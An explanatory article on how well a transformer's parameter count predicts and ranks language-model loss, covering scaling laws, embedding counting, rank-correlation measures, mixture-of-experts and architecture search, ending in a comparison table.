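# Parameter count as the baseline for predicting language-model performance

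## What does it mean to predict a language model's performance from its size?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training sets the model's numerical weights, and the number of those weights is its parameter count. Most current language models are transformers, but their designers still choose how many layers to stack, how wide to make them, and how to divide the weights within each. Each combination of these choices is an architecture, and a designer can usually train only a few of them.

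*LiteTransformerSearch* (Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues, 2022) searches for small models that run fast on laptops and other modest hardware. The options it allows combine into more than 10^54 architectures. Fully training even 1,200 of these small models took about 19,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly 16 hours each.

So the designer needs a quick way to guess which candidates would turn out best. Counting parameters takes only arithmetic on the dimensions of the architecture. It is also a sensible way to guess, because Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a transformer's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the count grows. Whether a method that takes more computation can do better depends first on what "best" means.

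### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in the models of Kaplan and colleagues) a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is the average of these penalties.

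Suppose the text reads "She skated across the frozen lake", and the model has already seen the first two words. It gives "across" a probability of 1/4, "the" 1/2, "frozen" 1/8 and "lake" 1/4. The penalties are 1.386, 0.693, 2.079 and 1.386. They add up to 5.545, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is e^1.386 = 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257.

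Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so both measures rank models in the same order, and lower is better for both. Equal drops in loss produce equal percentage drops in perplexity, so a drop of 0.05 in loss always cuts perplexity by about 5 percent. Comparisons require the same test text, split into tokens the same way, because a different vocabulary changes what counts as one prediction.

### Where the parameters sit

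A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per vocabulary entry. The length of that vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

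Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the comparisons with later tokens to minus infinity, so those tokens get zero weight. Without the mask the model could simply read off the answer during training. Neither the comparison nor the mask contains any trained weights. A fourth matrix then maps the averaged values back into the main vector. In a standard layer all four matrices are width × width, so attention holds 4 × width² parameters.

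The feed-forward part handles each position separately. One matrix expands the vector to four times its width, a simple nonlinear function acts on the result, and a second matrix shrinks it back. Each matrix holds 4 × width² parameters, which makes 8 × width² for the pair. Adding attention gives 12 × width² per layer, and for the whole stack

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Kaplan and colleagues use this approximation. It leaves out small terms such as biases, which grow with the width rather than its square.

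The formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 billion parameters for a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and 1.32 billion for one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288. The two models have similar parameter counts, although the first is eight times as deep as the second.

N excludes the embeddings and is what Javaheripi and colleagues call the decoder parameter count. For small models, "parameter count" can mean two very different numbers, depending on whether it includes the embeddings. With the vocabulary above and a context of 1,024 tokens, the token and position tables add 82 million parameters to the 48-layer model, under 6 percent of the number in its layers. In a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, the layers have about 393,000 parameters and the tables have 6.6 million, nearly 17 times as many.

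The factor of 12 also assumes standard proportions, which a designer can change. In general, a layer has 4 × width × attention width + 2 × width × feed-forward width parameters. Javaheripi and colleagues choose the feed-forward width separately for each layer, from a range of 256 to 4,096. A layer of width 512 with a feed-forward width of 1,024, half the usual figure, has 2.1 million parameters instead of 3.1 million.

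Some design choices don't change the parameter count. Attention usually runs as several "heads", each working on its own slice of the vector, and going from 2 heads to 8 adds no parameters if the total attention width stays the same. If the number of heads affects the loss, ranking models by size won't reflect that effect.

### Search spaces and predictors

A search space is the set of architectures a designer is willing to choose from. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that common search spaces contain anywhere from a few thousand to more than 10^20 architectures. Architecture search automatically selects one of them, trying to find the architecture with the lowest validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) after its weights have been optimized. This is difficult because measuring that loss for even one candidate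 requires training it.

A designer can make an architecture search easier by limiting it to variations on something that already works, but this rules out anything really new. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DARTS, a popular search space of repeated image-processing cells. A search there can find good networks of that family but not a transformer. The paper's own search space instead builds models from operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Newer methods drop the fixed space. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes language models that write architecture code directly, which makes the range of possible designs practically unlimited.

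A prediction method's accuracy depends on the set of candidate models it is tested on. Predicting performance from size is easy when the candidates range from tiny to large, but size may help very little when they are all about the same size or differ mainly in how their parts connect.

An architecture predictor is any method that estimates how well an architecture will perform, or where it will rank, without training it fully. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compares 31 predictors and separates the computation needed before the first prediction from the computation needed for each candidate. Stopping training halfway needs no preparation, but every candidate still takes half a training run. Fitting a statistical model to architectures with known results often requires hundreds of fully trained architectures first,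 but each prediction then takes less than a second. Other methods compute a score from an untrained network in one quick pass. Parameter count is also a predictor under this definition, and it requires almost no computation either beforehand or for each candidate.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To test a predictor, researchers take models whose final loss they already know, rank them by the predictor and by the loss, and measure how well the two orders agree. The usual measures are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Both run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), with values near 0 for unrelated orders. Here are five invented models, with rank 1 for the largest size and for the lowest loss:

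| Model | Parameters (non-embedding) | Size rank | Loss | Loss rank | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 160 million | 1 | 3.30 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 80 million | 2 | 3.20 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40 million | 3 | 3.25 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 20 million | 4 | 3.50 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 10 million | 5 | 3.70 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho works from the squared differences between ranks. For *n* models without ties,

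ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6 and *n* is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau compares models in pairs. A pair is concordant if the larger model has the lower loss, and discordant if it has the higher loss. The five models make ten pairs, of which two are discordant (A with B and A with C) and eight are concordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

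*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines tau as the probability of concordance minus the probability of discordance, so with no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the larger of two randomly chosen models is the better one 80 percent of the time. Rho has no such simple interpretation, but it gives more weight to large misplacements. If the errors had instead been two swaps of neighbours, A with B and D with E, tau would still be 0.6, but rho would rise to 0.8. A rho from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

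(There is a small trap with signs. Large models tend to have low losses, so the raw correlation between size and loss is negative. The convention here reverses it, so that 1 always means a perfect prediction.)

Neither rho nor tau depends on how close a predictor's estimates are to the actual losses. A predictor whose estimate is exactly 1.0 too high for each of the five models is useless for forecasting loss, yet its rho and tau are both 1. Another predictor might be exactly right about C, D and E but put A at 3.24 and B at 3.26. None of its estimates is off by more than 0.06, about 2 percent, but it reverses the order of the top three, and tau drops to 0.4. A designer choosing among these five models should prefer the first predictor, but someone deciding whether a model will be good enough to justify its training cost needs estimates like the second one's. Parameter count by itself gives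 only an order. Predicting loss from it requires a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to already trained models.

A correlation over the whole set can also hide mistakes at the top of the ranking, where the designer is choosing. The largest of the five models is A, which is only third best. Javaheripi and colleagues therefore report a second measure alongside rho, the overlap between the predictor's top group and the true one. In the example, the two largest models are A and B and the two best are B and C, so the overlap is one half.

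### Why a predictor needs a baseline

A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one must beat to be worth using. Size is the obvious baseline for architecture predictors because many scores rise with size whether or not they measure anything else. If a method computes some quantity for each part of a network and adds up the results, a network with more parts will tend to get a higher total. Since larger transformers also tend to perform better, the score will correlate with performance even when the quantity is close to meaningless.

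In *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, Serianni and Kalita (2023) trained 500 small transformers of the BERT type, which read text in both directions, and ranked them by their results on language-understanding tests. A score based on how sharply the attention heads focus reached a tau of 0.49, and parameter count reached 0.44. Much of the score's apparent skill came from model size, and its tau fell to 0.30 after they corrected it for the number of features summed in it. The corrected score ordered about 65 percent of pairs correctly, down from 75 percent, compared with 72 percent for parameter count.

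The survey by White, Safari and colleagues also reports, more broadly, that simple counts of parameters or arithmetic operations are surprisingly competitive with the leading scores for untrained networks. Javaheripi and colleagues conclude that the decoder parameter count should be a standard baseline in transformer search. Woehrle and colleagues instead require the architectures that their search finds to be smaller than the hand-designed models they compete with, so that extra parameters cannot explain better performance.

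A predictor's correlation with performance therefore means little until parameter count has been tested in the same way on the same models. A rho of 0.9 is impressive if parameter count alone gives 0.6, but the predictor is not worth the effort if parameter count already gives 0.95. An evaluation should measure how much the predictor improves the ranking for a designer who already has the parameter counts, and identify which property of the architectures accounts for the improvement.

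## How does loss depend on parameter count, and which parameters count?

Ranking models by size makes sense only if loss depends on size in a regular way. The classic evidence that it does comes from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, a roughly two-million-fold range. Their dataset, WebText2, held about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run took 250,000 steps of roughly 524,000 tokens each, or about six passes through the dataset, and most models had nearly stopped improving by the end.

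### The 2020 law

The final losses fell along the curve

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N is the non-embedding parameter count, α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13. The formula gives a loss of 4.02 for a model with 1 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.30 for 1.5 billion. (N_c is the size at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1. Its value depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning.)

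This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.949, a reduction of about 5 percent. Multiplying N by ten reduces the loss by 16 percent. Halving the loss requires about 9,000 times as many parameters.

The law applies only when parameter count is what limits performance, so the model must train on enough text and until its loss levels off. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid overfitting, which is learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text. For a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of their dataset. On a smaller fixed amount of text, the loss stops falling as N grows. The fit also excludes single-layer models, as well as the largest models, whose training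 had not converged.

A power law fitted the losses better than alternatives such as a logarithm, but they had no theory that predicted it. The power law must eventually fail, because it approaches zero loss as parameter count grows, and no model can predict text perfectly.

Within its range, the law is fairly robust. The same models' losses on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell with nearly the same exponent, so the ranking by size doesn't depend on testing with text from pages linked on Reddit. But it does depend on comparing only transformers. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones.

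Random variation between training runs also limits how finely any law of this kind can rank models. Training the same model twice from different random starting weights changed the loss by roughly 0.02. At a loss of 3, the law predicts the same difference for a 9 percent change in N. If two candidates are closer in size than that, chance can easily determine which has the lower loss, even if the law is exactly right.

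### The shape test

To test whether loss depends on anything besides N, Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied one feature of the architecture at a time. Changing the number of attention heads doesn't affect N, but when they changed the number of layers, they adjusted the width to keep 12 × layers × width² constant. They made a similar adjustment when they varied the feed-forward width. Over a wide range of shapes, the loss varied by only a few percent.

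The most striking comparison in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is between a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 and one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The shallow model's loss was within 3 percent of the deep one's. By the formula, the shallow model has about 1.32 billion parameters and the deep one about 1.47 billion. Having 11 percent more parameters should lower the loss by only 0.8 percent (1.114^−0.076 ≈ 0.992), and the researchers had already corrected for such differences using the fitted curve. The shape can therefore account for the remaining gap of up to 3 percent.

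A 3 percent difference in loss is tiny next to the difference between a model with a million parameters and one with a billion. But α is so low that, according to the same law, lowering the loss by 3 percent through size alone would take 48 percent more parameters. Shape could therefore matter more than parameter count to a designer choosing among models of about the same size.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, propose a reason for the loss being so flat. They split the effect of size into one term for width and one for depth:

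L = c_w / width + c_d / layers + (a term for limited training) + L₀

On their account, a narrow model has too few dimensions to keep all the features of language apart, and a shallow model has fewer layers over which to average out its errors. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. If N is fixed, a wider model has to be shallower, so the width term falls and the depth term rises. Loss is lowest when the ratio of width to depth is c_w / (2c_d), where small changes in the two terms cancel.

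Using constants fitted to published training runs, Liu and Gore put that ratio at about 64. They calculate that any ratio between roughly 20 and 180 raises the avoidable part of the loss by less than 5 percent. This agrees with the general finding of the shape test, but the formula works less well at the extremes. The 6-layer model has a ratio of 715, where the width and depth terms add up to about twice their minimum. That would probably raise the loss by roughly a tenth, well above the 3 percent that Kaplan's team measured. Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, and six layers may be too few for it to apply.

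### Why the 2020 law leaves out embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues found that models of different depths fell on separate curves when loss was plotted against total parameters, but on a single curve when embedding parameters were left out. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme depth-to-width ratios did not fit that curve.

The reason is that embeddings and layers grow differently with width. Take a model with 2 layers and a width of 640, and another with 8 layers and a width of 320. Halving the width cuts each layer to a quarter of its size, so four times as many layers bring the count back to where it was:

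| | 2 layers, width 640 | 8 layers, width 320 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in the layers | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Parameters in the embedding tables | 32.8 million | 16.4 million |
| Total | 42.7 million | 26.2 million |

The embedding tables hold (50,257 + 1,024) × width parameters, so the wider model has twice as many embedding parameters. If the two models reach about the same loss, as the shape test suggests, they fall at about the same point on a plot of loss against non-embedding parameters. On a plot against total parameters, the wider, shallower model is farther right because it has 1.6 times as many, so the deeper model appears to need fewer parameters to reach the same loss. Repeating the comparison at many sizes produces a separate curve for each depth.

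The curves converge for large models because the number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width, while the number in the embedding tables grows only linearly.

So widening the embedding table adds many parameters but apparently does little to improve how well the model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues took this to mean that the table could be smaller without hurting performance. The result also makes sense because the model uses only one of the table's 50,257 rows to represent the token at each position.

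### How the count affected advice on model size

Leaving out the embeddings had a side effect on a different question, which is how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is

C ≈ 6ND

where D is the number of training tokens. The same C can pay for a large model and a little text or a small model and a lot of text. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as C^0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, got a very different answer. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, counting the embeddings, and found that the best size grows as about C^0.5. With ten times the computation, the 2020 result calls for a model more than five times as large, and the 2022 result for one about three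 times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, regardless of how long the run needed to be. Later work found that the schedule explains little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024) showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that much of the difference between the two teams' exponents comes from how they counted parameters. They started from the law that Hoffmann's team had fitted, converted its total counts into non-embedding counts, and simulated training runs at the model sizes of the 2020 study. The simulated runs gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when analysed by total count and 0.74 when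 analysed by non-embedding count.

This happens because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models. In their approximation, embeddings are half of all parameters when the layers hold about 10 million, but add less than 5 percent when the layers hold a billion. As a small model grows, its non-embedding count therefore rises faster than its total count, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. The distortion fades in large models, but many of the models in the 2020 study were small.

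Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found two more causes. They reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed it step by step, analysing over 900 training runs in all. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the exponent moved as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 |
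| Counting the output layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their fixed batch size, the amount of text in each training step.)

The output layer turns the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Models often reuse the embedding table for this, which Porian and colleagues suggest is why Kaplan's team also left the layer out when counting computation. But unlike an embedding lookup, the output layer performs a full matrix multiplication that uses every row of the table at every position. Omitting it understates the computation by about 10 percent for the larger models in their experiments and about 90 percent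 for the smaller ones.

In the 2020 study, the warmup, during which the learning rate gradually rises at the start of training, lasted 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model, that could be longer than the optimal length of the whole training run. By contrast, correcting the mismatched learning-rate decay that Hoffmann's team suspected lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final set-up reached 0.497 without any decay.

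Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies use total parameters. They see no reason to exclude embeddings if these capture real properties of language, and they cite research suggesting that they do. Porian and colleagues count the output layer but not the input table. Both choices make sense for deciding how to allocate computation, because the output layer uses a meaningful amount of it. Neither paper shows that total parameters would better rank models of different depths trained on the same text, the comparison in which Kaplan's non-embedding count worked so well. In a search over small models, total and non-embedding counts can produce quite different rankings.

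### Adding the training data

The 2020 formula says nothing about the amount of text, and it has no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law with both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the total count, including embeddings, and the α is not the α of the 2020 law.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. After "She skated across the frozen", the next word might be "lake", "pond" or "river", and even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The term A/N^α is the loss added because a transformer with N parameters, even when perfectly trained, predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added because training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

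The constants that Hoffmann's team first published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of each point in a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also biased the data term by about 13 percent at typical amounts of text. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Those values give:

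| Total parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.281 | 0.356 | 2.454 |
| 500 million | 100 billion | 1.817 | 0.455 | 0.197 | 2.469 |

Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters cuts the size term by 21 percent but the whole loss by only 3 percent, because the other two terms don't change. The benefit keeps shrinking as models grow, and doubling the size of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens lowers the loss by less than 1 percent. The 2020 law's figure of 5 percent per doubling therefore applies only to fairly small models.

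(The exponents 0.076 and 0.348 look further apart than they are. The 2020 exponent describes the whole loss, and the later one describes only the part that depends on size. With unlimited text, the whole loss under the corrected law falls with a local exponent of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion.)

Under the two-variable law, parameter count alone can rank models if they all train on the same number of tokens. E and B/D^β are then the same for every model, and A/N^α falls as N rises, so the larger model has the lower loss. If the number of tokens varies, the larger model may not have the lower loss. In the table, the model with 500 million parameters beats the one with 1 billion because it trained on five times as much text.

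The argument doesn't need precise constants, because ranking at a fixed D only requires A and α to be positive. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 125 on A and 1,293 on B. The usual fitting method tries a grid of starting values, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the limits and spacing of that grid as entirely heuristic. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the law predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and that the errors grow as the gap in computation widens. These problems matter a great deal for forecasting a loss.

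The same goes for some mistakes in counting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) checked the parameter counts that Hoffmann's team had reported for 50 models against the standard formula. All 50 differed from it, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduces 44 of the reported counts. Yet the fitted law barely changed when the standard counts were used instead. If every count is wrong by the same factor, a different value of A compensates for the error.

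Adding the same number to every parameter count distorts the fit more, because it changes the small models' counts by the largest proportion. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction gave fitted values of α from 0.199 to 0.481. Such a shift would keep the models in the same order, but including embedding parameters can change the order, because their number depends on the model's width.

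### What counts as the same recipe

The constants depend on how the model is trained. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law for C4, another collection of web text, with the two exponents required to be equal, and obtained 0.353 for both. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion language models, which learn to restore deliberately corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. For a given amount of computation, the paper recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Hoffmann's law does, and a correspondingly smaller model. Loss varies with size differently for models trained in different ways, so their sizes alone can't show which is better.

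A fair test of parameter count would train each model about equally well, which may require different settings for different sizes. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 when the amount of computation was small, but made little difference when it was large. Under the 2020 law, doubling the size of a model with a loss of 4 lowers its loss by only about 0.2. So using the same settings for every model can exaggerate the advantage of size if those settings suit large models better.

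Researchers typically study scaling laws with every factor other than scale held constant, including architecture, as Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. Porian and colleagues note that many different models have size N, and that L(N, D) would ideally be the loss of the best one, trained in the best way. In practice they used one configuration for each size, which came from earlier searching and tuning. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) makes the selection explicit by varying the training settings as well as N and D, then fitting the law only to the lowest loss for each pair of N and D.

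The smooth curve therefore passes through one good model at each size. An architecture search considers many models at each size, including bad ones, and the curve doesn't show how much their losses vary. Parameter count will rank the candidates well if this variation is small compared with the effect of size across the search space, but if it is large, the ranking could be poor even when the scaling law fits perfectly.

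### When parameters and computation come apart

The laws above come from dense transformers, which apply every weight in their layers exactly once to each token. In these models, N is the number of values the model can store, and it also determines the computation per token, which is about 2N operations to make a prediction and 6N during training. In some other architectures, the number of stored values and the computation per token can vary independently.

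A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. The model's total parameter count includes every expert, while its active parameter count includes only the weights used on a given token. By contrast, a model that reuses layers passes each token through the same weights several times, so it does more computation than a model with the same number of parameters that uses each layer once.

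Four invented models show how far the counts can diverge. Each has a width of 1,024 and passes every token through 24 layers, and the figures leave out embeddings and routers:

| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters applied per token, counting repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 302 million | 302 million |
| 8 experts per layer, 2 used | 1,711 million | 503 million |
| 16 experts per layer, 1 used | 3,322 million | 302 million |
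| 8 different layers, each used 3 times | 101 million | 302 million |

Each layer has 4 × width² attention parameters and 8 × width² parameters per expert. In units of width², the model with 8 experts therefore stores 4 + 8 × 8 = 68 per layer and uses 4 + 2 × 8 = 20 per token. The model with 16 experts has almost twice as many stored parameters but 40 percent fewer active ones, so the two counts rank these models in opposite orders. Three of the four models use the same number of parameters per token, but the largest of the three stores 33 times as many as the smallest. These three models are unlikely to all reach the same loss.

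In a brief discussion of mixture-of-experts models, Hoffmann and colleagues say that these models have a large effective size for relatively little computation, which suggests that the active parameter count understates their effective size. They also cite earlier work by Aidan Clark and colleagues, who found that adding experts helps less as the model gets larger. This suggests that the total count overstates the effective size of the largest models, since it counts every extra expert in full. Clark's team predicted loss from both model size and the number of experts, so they evidently did not expect a single count to be enough. However, their analysis used a fixed number of training tokens, and Hoffmann's team suspect that it underestimated the benefit of experts.

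Other researchers avoid the problem by leaving these models out. Liu and colleagues, for instance, excluded them from a database of 92 language models to keep the architectures comparable.

Total and active parameter counts give the same ranking when every candidate has the same number of experts, uses the same number per token, and has layers with standard proportions, because the two counts are then proportional. The rankings can differ when the search also changes how many experts there are or how many the router picks. A predictor tested on such a search space should have to beat both counts, since beating only the worse one would prove little.

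Kaplan and colleagues compared standard transformers with recurrent ones, which apply the same layers repeatedly. The recurrent models had slightly lower losses at equal stored parameter counts, but slightly higher losses at equal computation. So running a layer again helps, but less than spending the same computation on a new layer with its own weights. Ranking models by stored parameters would place the recurrent ones a little too low, and counting a layer's parameters each time it runs would place them a little too high.

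The disagreement over whether to count embeddings is partly the same problem on a smaller scale. An input embedding table is like a layer with 50,257 experts that uses one per token, so it stores far more parameters than it applies to any one token. When a model also uses the table as its output layer, it applies the same parameters again, this time using every row. A dense transformer has no other large component whose stored and applied counts differ, so its non-embedding count can serve as a single measure of size.

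## How well does parameter count rank transformers in an architecture search?

Javaheripi and colleagues tested how well size ranks a large and varied set of candidates, which a scaling law alone doesn't show. They drew architectures at random, trained all of them, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by non-embedding parameter count. The two agreed almost perfectly, and *LiteTransformerSearch* relies on that agreement to search without training any candidates.

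### What the search can choose

The search varies two existing designs, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. Their layers are much alike, but Transformer-XL also carries information over from the previous stretch of text, which helps it use longer contexts. The options are:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Layers | 2 to 16 |
| Width | 128 to 1,024, in steps of 64 |
| Feed-forward width | 256 to 4,096, in steps of 64 |
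| Attention heads | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Embedding width | 128, 256 or 512 |
| Embedding factor *k* | 1, 2 or 4 |

Each layer can have its own feed-forward width and number of heads. The feed-forward width must be at least twice the model's width, because models below that limit may fail to train. The factor *k* shortens the vectors of rarer tokens, which makes the embedding table smaller. With *k* = 1, all tokens get vectors of the same length.

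One layer can have up to 61 feed-forward widths and 3 head counts, or 183 combinations, so 16 layers can combine in about 10^36 ways. (The published total of over 10^54 seems to let the width differ between layers too, although every model listed in the paper keeps one width throughout. With a single width, the total is nearer 10^37.)

### How the search works

The search looks for models with low perplexity, low latency (the time a model takes to run) and low peak memory use. These goals conflict, so it returns a set of best trade-offs, called the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other candidate improves on one of the three measures without being worse on another. Each round goes as follows:

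1. Pick some models from the current frontier as parents.
2. Create new candidates by randomly changing a parent or by combining two parents.
3. Count each candidate's non-embedding parameters, and assume that a higher count means a lower perplexity.
4. Run each candidate on the target device, and record its latency and peak memory.
5. Recompute the frontier from all the candidates so far.

Step 4 works without training because a model's running time depends on the dimensions of its weight matrices and hardly at all on their values.

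Javaheripi's team ran the search for 30 rounds with a population of 100, made up of 20 parents, 40 altered models and 40 combinations. The search took 0.9 hours on a TITAN Xp graphics processor, 2.6 hours on an Intel Core i7 and 17.2 hours on an ARM core. Fully training one 16-layer Transformer-XL on their larger dataset took 15.8 hours on a machine with eight V100 graphics processors. A designer who uses this method has to train only the model they choose from the frontier.

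### The ranking test

Step 3 is the weak point because it replaces a measurement with an assumption. To check the assumption, Javaheripi and colleagues drew 200 random architectures from each of the two designs and trained them fully, which took over 25,000 GPU hours. They used WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the One Billion Word benchmark, which is about ten times as large. Non-embedding parameter count had a rho of 0.97 with final perplexity on WikiText-103 and 0.99 on the One Billion Word benchmark.

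Javaheripi's team published their results, and later researchers test other predictors on the GPT-2 models trained on WikiText-103, which they call the GPT-2 benchmark. In *LPZero*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 architectures from this benchmark and found a tau of 0.847 for non-embedding parameter count. At that tau, the larger of two randomly chosen models has the lower perplexity about 92 percent of the time.

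The search conditions favored parameter count as a way to rank models. Models of the same design trained for the same number of steps on a given dataset, so none could make up for a small size with extra training. The candidates also varied a lot in size, with the frontier in one search running from about 4 million to 99 million non-embedding parameters. Under the 2020 scaling law, an increase that large lowers the loss by about 21 percent, while Kaplan's team found that shape changes the loss by only a few percent.

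A high rho is only useful if it leads the search to good models. To check whether it did, Javaheripi's team fully trained all 1,200 Transformer-XL models that one search had sampled and found the true frontier of perplexity against latency. The models that parameter count had placed on the frontier were, on average, within 0.6 percent of the true frontier's perplexity at similar latency. This is a difference of about 0.006 in loss, well below the 0.02 that Kaplan's team saw between two training runs of the same model.

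However, parameter count had guided the search that produced these 1,200 models. If the search space contains small models that perform unusually well, the search may never have sampled them, and they would be missing from the "true" frontier too.

### Short training as a rival predictor

The obvious alternative to counting parameters is to train every candidate briefly and see which is ahead. On the same 1,200 models, this did slightly worse:

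| Predictor | Training steps | Graphics-processor hours | Rho with final perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-embedding count | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Short training | 500 | 231 | 0.92 |
| Longer partial training | 5,000 | 2,690 | 0.96 |
| Full training | 40,000 | 19,024 | 1.00 |

So 5,000 steps cost about 2.2 hours per model and still ranked the models a little less well than their sizes did.

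This was probably not the best version of short training, though. The learning rate warmed up over 1,000 steps, so the 500-step runs stopped when it was halfway to its peak. The 5,000-step runs stopped long before the learning rate had finished falling, and models often improve a good deal in that last phase. A short run with its own complete learning-rate schedule might have ranked the models better.

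Short training can also detect differences between architectures that don't change their size, which is a big advantage. Fu, Dong and colleagues use it for this reason in *Nemotron-Flash* (2025). Their candidates mix attention with operations that need less compute, such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. They train each candidate on 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and report a rho of 0.888 between the short-run and full-run perplexities. Each candidate takes about two hours on 32 A100 graphics processors, or about 64 processor-hours.

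A rho of 0.888 looks worse than the 0.98 for parameter count, but the two numbers come from very different sets of models. Fu and colleagues also publish results for seven architectures that they scaled to run at about the same speed:

| Architecture | Parameters | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba2 with feed-forward layers | 889 million | 21.43 |
| GLA | 862 million | 22.67 |
| DeltaNet | 852 million | 20.90 |
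| Mixture found by the search | 837 million | 20.70 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 672 million | 21.98 |
| Sliding-window attention | 616 million | 23.33 |
| Mamba2 alone | 601 million | 23.14 |

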